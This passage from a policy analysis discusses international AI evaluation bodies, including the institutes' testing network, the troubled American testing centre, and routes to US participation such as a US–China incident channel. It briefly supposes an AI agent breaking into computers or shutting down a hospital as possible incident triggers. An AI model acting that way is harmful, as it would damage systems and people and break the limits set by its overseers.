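Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the network, so the people best placed to spot the judges' mistakes in these languages had little or no control over the grading.

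Money doesn't fully explain the division of work, since Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. The published records don't show whether either country wanted to do more. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. That would make an exercise slower to organise, but if only two or three institutes can run a test, the tests could stop if one of them lost its funding.

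By November 2026, Adan and colleagues still counted only three published joint exercises. Singapore and South Korea had meanwhile followed up the agent test by themselves, examining whether agents leaked data during 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). Two institutes can probably agree on a test faster than ten can, and their test might not have happened without the earlier exercise.

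### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, hosted by the American centre. They renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", which American officials had also removed from their own institute's name earlier that year.

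The network's members agreed on some basic rules, which are set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from AISI, the British institute. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. These rules are standard in other sciences, but AI companies and outside testers have often used different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

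They could not agree on how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it, or on how much to publish about dangerous abilities.

In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first full guidance document, which covers how to choose tests, compare results and find out the most a model can do. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

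The United States therefore still has considerable influence over the network's methods, even though it has stayed out of the recent tests. NIST says that American participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests". Other members may not like that language, but they get American technical work and can ignore any part they think is wrong.

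### The state of the American centre

The American centre is in poor condition. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. As of November, the head of NIST was also acting director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

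The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June officials told it to hold back its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's executive order on AI, though it kept testing models internally. Members of Congress began asking about the pause in August. It was supposed to be temporary, but it was still in force five months after it began. The pause can't explain why the United States missed the joint tests of 2025, but it would make joining a new test awkward, since the network publishes its results.

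The White House asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, and in October it was planning to bring three of them, all senior, onto its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The three would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

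The centre could use more money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Another published figure is $15 million, but the lower one seems better supported because it is a recent figure for the centre's annual allocation and fits the comparison with Britain. The British institute's budget is nearly $90 million, and $15 million would be about a sixth of that. Either sum is small, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

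### What informality buys

Neither arrangement needed a treaty or a UN vote. Bengio's team can publish an update when an important model appears, and a few institutes can start a test without waiting for 190 governments. The network's members also run their own experiments and find out where the methods fail, which no assessment panel can do.

Informal arrangements are easier for the United States to join and to leave. The US government withdrew from the Report's panel without a vote, speech or explanation. It has stayed in the network, perhaps because the network mostly produces methods, which American officials can help to write and American companies can use. By contrast, no government controls the Report's conclusions about how dangerous AI is.

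Both arrangements now depend heavily on Britain. A future British government could stop paying for the Report, and no treaty would oblige another country to take over. Bengio's team has also relied on AI summits to present it, and the summits' hosts have had very different priorities. The network's members changed its name and purpose at a single meeting. The UN Panel, by contrast, has a resolution behind it and a right to brief the General Assembly.

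Most countries have no part in the Report or the institutes' network. About 160 UN members nominated nobody to the Report's panel. The network has one African member and none from Latin America, and China, which makes many of the leading open models, is not a member. A small group can agree on technical questions fairly quickly, but governments outside it have little reason to treat its conclusions as their own.

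It is hard to show that either product has changed a government's policy. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 Report and praised it as a guide for policymakers, but neither named a law or decision that it had influenced. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are turning companies' voluntary safety practices into legal requirements, but they do not credit the Report. It might have played some part, but its influence is hard to trace because it summarizes other people's research and makes no recommendations. An official who acts on it can cite the original studies instead.

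The Report's influence on other advisers is easier to see. The UN Panel's report of July 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" that also appears in the Report published that February, as expected, since Bengio leads both. The network has mainly influenced its own members, who now share some testing methods and know more about which ones don't work.

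## How could a body win American participation, or start without it?

The United States could take part in an international research body without formally joining, and formal membership might not outlast a change of president. Supporters could start the body without the US, build a club of US allies, expand the talks between Washington and Beijing, work with American companies and scientists, or wait for a different US government. They can try several of these at once, though some conflict.

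### What joining would require

The hardest way for the United States to join is by treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the nuclear test ban treaty, which President Clinton had signed. Congress can instead authorise membership through an ordinary law, as it did for the World Health Organization in 1948. That takes a majority in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. For smaller commitments, the president or a government department can sign an executive agreement without a new vote in Congress. For example, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation signed the 1997 agreement on CERN's collider.

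The UN Panel has no member states, so a friendlier president could support it without joining anything. Officials could attend its briefings, contribute money and share information.

Leaving is much easier than joining. The Constitution doesn't say who can withdraw from a treaty, and presidents have usually done it alone. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court threw the case out in 1979. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Congress can try to prevent withdrawals, as it did in 2023 with a law that stops a president from leaving NATO without the Senate's approval or an act of Congress. No president has tested that law, and an AI body is unlikely to get similar protection soon.

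Congress would also have to approve any regular contribution, usually one year at a time. In late 2006 the United States signed an agreement to help build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. A year later Congress cut almost all of the $160 million the administration had requested for it. Presidents can hold back money too. In August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $4.9 billion of foreign spending Congress had already approved, including money for international organisations. A new body would therefore be wise to spend American money on extra projects and pay its permanent staff from other countries' contributions.

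### Five routes

| Route | American objection it addresses | Main cost | Sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start without the United States | None directly, but the body no longer needs American consent | Higher bills for members and less secure access to models | An American company changes a model after the body tests it |
| Club of allies | Authoritarian influence | China and most poorer countries stay outside | The US testing centre rejoins the network's joint tests |
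| US–China technical core | Loss of control over the agenda | Secrecy, and dependence on relations between two rivals | The two sides name technical staff and warn each other about a real incident |
| Companies, universities and scientists | Sovereignty, since the government joins nothing | Conflicts of interest, and access that can end at any time | A company signs a lasting access agreement with no veto over the findings |
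| A change in Washington | None, since it relies on new people taking a different view | Delay, perhaps until 2029 | Congress pays for American participation by law |

### Starting without the United States

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The first 22 leaders to endorse it included those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By the end of October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert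 Orr.

The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That is more cautious than the call to create an international AI agency that PYMNTS describes. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems passed certain levels of capability. Most of that is closer to regulation than research. A research body would be better suited to the statement's more modest request, that countries in different regions have access to scientific expertise and to testers they can trust.

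LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers could pool money for safety research institutes, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep some choice over the technology they use. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help to organise them. Britain would bring the most useful asset, an institute that already tests unreleased models, but it would also risk the most because the institute's early access to those models depends on American goodwill.

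LaForge and Orr also want middle powers to use their combined markets as leverage, by requiring companies that sell there to accept testing before release and independent audits. This could be a powerful threat because most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad. It could also provoke tariffs, which Trump threatened in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A research body that helped to decide which products could enter a market would also confirm the American suspicion that international science leads to regulation. The founders could reduce this problem by leaving decisions about market access entirely to governments, although governments could still use the body's published findings.

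The International Renewable Energy Agency, which advises governments but has no power to regulate them, is an encouraging precedent. In January 2009, 75 countries signed its founding statute in Bonn without the United States. The US signed that June, a few months after Barack Obama took office, and became a full member in 2011. But in January 2026 the Trump administration put the agency on its list of 66 organisations to leave. Open membership can help the US join quickly under a willing president, but it won't persuade one who doesn't want to join, and the agency had to be able to survive an American departure.

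A new AI body could follow the same approach by publishing its terms of entry at the start and setting a budget it can meet without American dues. It could let American agencies join a single project first, as they did at CERN. It should not reserve a board seat for the United States or delay important decisions until the US decides whether to join, because either would give influence to a country that had contributed nothing. A consensus rule would also be risky, since a reluctant latecomer could use it to block the work.

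LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common safety agenda and agreed "red lines" for frontier AI to the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. Governments would find it hard to agree on red lines by then. More modestly, they could choose a host country, set a first budget and list the institutes willing to share their testers, all without designing a new UN agency.

### A club of allies

A body limited to a small group of democracies would address the American complaint about authoritarian influence, and the administration has said that it will work with "like-minded nations". Stanford's plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute is the most detailed design of this kind.

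The best evidence that a club could attract Trump comes from his first term. In 2020 the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI after long resisting it. Michael Kratsios, who was then the US chief technology officer and now rejects global governance of AI, defended joining partly as a way for democracies to counter China's use of the technology. But the partnership had little visible influence on frontier AI, and in 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's. The United States also remains a member of the institutes' network, though it has taken no part in the network's recent joint tests. These examples suggest that a club can fairly easily get the United States to join but may struggle to get it to do much of the work.

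Membership also might not guarantee allies computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in other countries. Although Singapore helped lead the network's joint tests, a laboratory there might now need American permission to buy chips.

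Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. If he enforces this, a joint institute outside the United States will find it harder to rent computing power from the American companies that own most of it. An institute inside the United States would have the computers, but an order like the one in June 2026 could stop its foreign staff from using the models.

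A club would therefore need a written agreement covering access to both chips and models. Without one, the other members would give up Chinese participation and much of their credibility with poorer countries in return for fairly little.

### A core built by Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held a dialogue on AI under Trump in September 2026. After the summit in Washington that month, they announced another round and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China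 called them the AI Dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November.

It is unclear whether officials held that exchange as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of their talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

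Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Neither government has offered anything closer to a research programme. After the summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check this.

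Trump seems more willing to limit AI in a private deal with Xi than in a forum where other countries have a say. On the day he met Xi, he told other leaders at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bilateral talks suit him because he can decide what to discuss and end them whenever he likes.

Even a simple warning system needs considerable technical work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He suggested that dedicated technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutions. Kyle Chan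 of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital.

Those staff could gradually do more, first comparing their definitions of an incident, then their methods of testing for the behaviour behind it, and later inviting other countries to join. Cooperation on detecting nuclear tests developed in a similar way during the Cold War. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists from both blocs and from neutral countries to study detection methods. They spent about 20 years improving these methods and running trials, and the monitoring system of the 1996 test-ban treaty grew out of their work. The United States kept hosting monitoring stations and paying part of the cost even after the Senate rejected the treaty.

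This precedent shows that scientists from rival states can do useful work long before their governments agree on rules. The work would be harder in AI. Seismologists can detect a large underground explosion from another continent, but AI testers would have to either get access to the other country's models or trust its account of what had happened.

The political foundation is also weak. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Chinese officials no longer knew whom to talk to in a divided administration. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

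Other countries would get little from this route at first. Neither government has promised to publish what it learns, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. For now, the channel could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between two nuclear powers, but a minister in Kenya or Brazil would still need another source of advice.

### Companies, universities and scientists

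American scientists already work on international AI assessments without their government's involvement, and the universities of the US Academic Alliance have nominated IPCC authors themselves. This gives an assessment panel most of the scientific benefit of American participation.

Testing requires the companies' cooperation, and some people in the industry now have a reason to want an international body. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so it has an interest in a reliable way to check that they are slowing down too. In July 2026 a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools that could verify that AI development had slowed and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Its supporters want these tools built with international coordination, according to Fortune (2026).

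Finding a way to verify a slowdown is a research problem. For example, scientists could look for ways to confirm how much computing power a company is using to train a model without seeing the model itself. Several companies could help with the experiments, and no government would have to promise in advance to use the result. But regulators could also use tools for verifying a slowdown, and an administration that fears falling behind China might try to stop American companies from helping to develop them.

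The heads of the companies have made similar statements. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development, according to The Straits Times. Such statements are easy to make, and each man might hope a general slowdown would hurt his competitors more than his own company. Letting a foreign body publish an unwelcome test result would be much better evidence that they meant it.

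The White House accord could help indirectly. On 3 December the administration agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. A committee of independent board members should also meet by then to review whether the company is keeping to the accord. The deadlines don't cover publishing the auditors' reports, so outsiders may learn nothing from the audits. But a company that has already prepared its records for an auditor could show them to international scientists with little extra work.

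Companies can withdraw voluntary help, and the US government can forbid it. A body could reduce the first risk by signing the same agreement with several companies, for a fixed number of years and with a clear right to publish. It can't do much about the second. It should also avoid taking most of its money from the companies it tests, even if they are the easiest source.

### A change in Washington

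Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 (St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, 2026). By the next morning, with some races undecided, they led by 228 seats to 139 in the House and 54 to 44 in the Senate, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), which cited The New York Times and The Associated Press. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later put the Democratic totals at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House.

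Trump can veto any bill, and has said that Congress will therefore "have to come to us". Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If Wiblin's totals are right and every Democrat votes in favour, an override would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, while breaking a filibuster would need four Republican senators. A bill on American membership of an AI body might therefore have enough votes to pass Congress but not enough to override a veto.

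Wiblin describes several ways Congress could make progress anyway. It could pass measures that both parties like, perhaps including a duty to report AI incidents to Congress and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. It could put money for CAISI, the government's testing centre, into a budget or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto. Senators could question nominees for AI-related posts and reject some of them. Committees could make AI company staff testify under oath, for example about models in training or unpublished safety tests.

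He was writing about American regulation, but much of this would also help an international body. A better-funded CAISSI could afford to rejoin the network's tests, and Congress could make that a condition of the money. Mandatory incident reporting would provide the domestic system that Triolo thinks a US–China channel needs. Public hearings might help an assessment panel the most, because it can use only evidence it can see. Sworn testimony about a company's unpublished tests would add evidence that anyone could cite.

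Congress can offer money and demand reports, but it can't conduct diplomacy for the president or make him send delegates, sign an agreement or submit a treaty to the Senate. He may also comply with a law only nominally, by sending someone junior with instructions to do nothing.

Public opinion gives supporters some hope. According to Wiblin, about four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But people who want American safety rules don't necessarily want an international body. Wiblin favours slowing AI down, so he may overestimate Congress's support for regulation, although he doubts it has enough votes for strong rules.

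The new Congress could make the Chinese route harder, because even if it is friendlier to AI safety, it may be less supportive of research with Chinese scientists. Wiblin expects both parties to support tighter controls on chip exports to China, which he thinks would improve America's position in any later negotiation. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably cross a red line for Beijing.

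A new president won't take office until January 2029, and might not care about the subject either. A shocking accident could change the politics sooner. Wiblin advises people to draft laws now, because legislators will have little time to think in the days after a disaster. Supporters of an international body could likewise prepare a short membership bill, with a budget and rules for handling secret information. Otherwise Congress might pass a hurried law that cuts off foreign testers along with everyone else.

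### Concessions on design

Founders could also design the body to be more acceptable to Washington. The usual suggestions are a narrow technical mandate, a ban on policy recommendations, open selection of members and a host outside the UN. But each of these could make the body less useful or less legitimate for other countries, and the United States may still refuse to join.

To win American participation, the body could limit its mandate to subjects such as testing methods and incident reports. The US has stayed in the institutes' network, which does roughly this, which suggests a narrow mandate could help. But many developing countries care more about building their own capacity to use AI than about safety. If the body leaves out capacity building, they have less reason to contribute or to trust its findings.

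Giving up policy recommendations is a less promising concession, because the UN Panel has already done so and the United States still voted against appointing its members. Leaving out recommendations also disappoints governments without their own experts, which may not know how to act on a list of findings. Separate advisers could help those governments apply the findings, as long as the scientists' report made no recommendations.

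The critics' argument does not apply to open selection. Published criteria and declarations of interest would address a reasonable American complaint and make the body more trustworthy to everyone else. The drawbacks are small, but selecting only on scientific reputation could fill the panel with people from a few rich universities, so the founders would still need rules on regional balance.

Moving the body outside the UN would remove the complaint about the UN's mandate, and an independent scientific organisation could probably hire people and publish faster. But this option has the biggest drawbacks. Poorer countries value the UN because they have an equal voice there. Governments would also have to either abandon the existing UN Panel or pay for two bodies.

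A body that made all four concessions would look a lot like the institutes' network, so Washington might join it and still contribute little.

The founders could limit the damage by making most of the concessions in one programme and leaving the rest of the body unchanged. For example, a technical group outside the UN, with its own budget and membership, could develop tests and compare incident reports. American agencies could join that group while the UN Panel continued to write broad reports for all countries. This would cost more, and the two groups might sometimes disagree in public.

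The founders should also get something specific in return for any concessions. Other countries can replace American dues, but not access to unreleased American models. In exchange for a narrower mandate or a different host, the founders could ask for a written promise that Washington will not block companies from giving the body that access. A later president could break the promise, but testers would at least have a clear agreement to cite when the next order to block access came.
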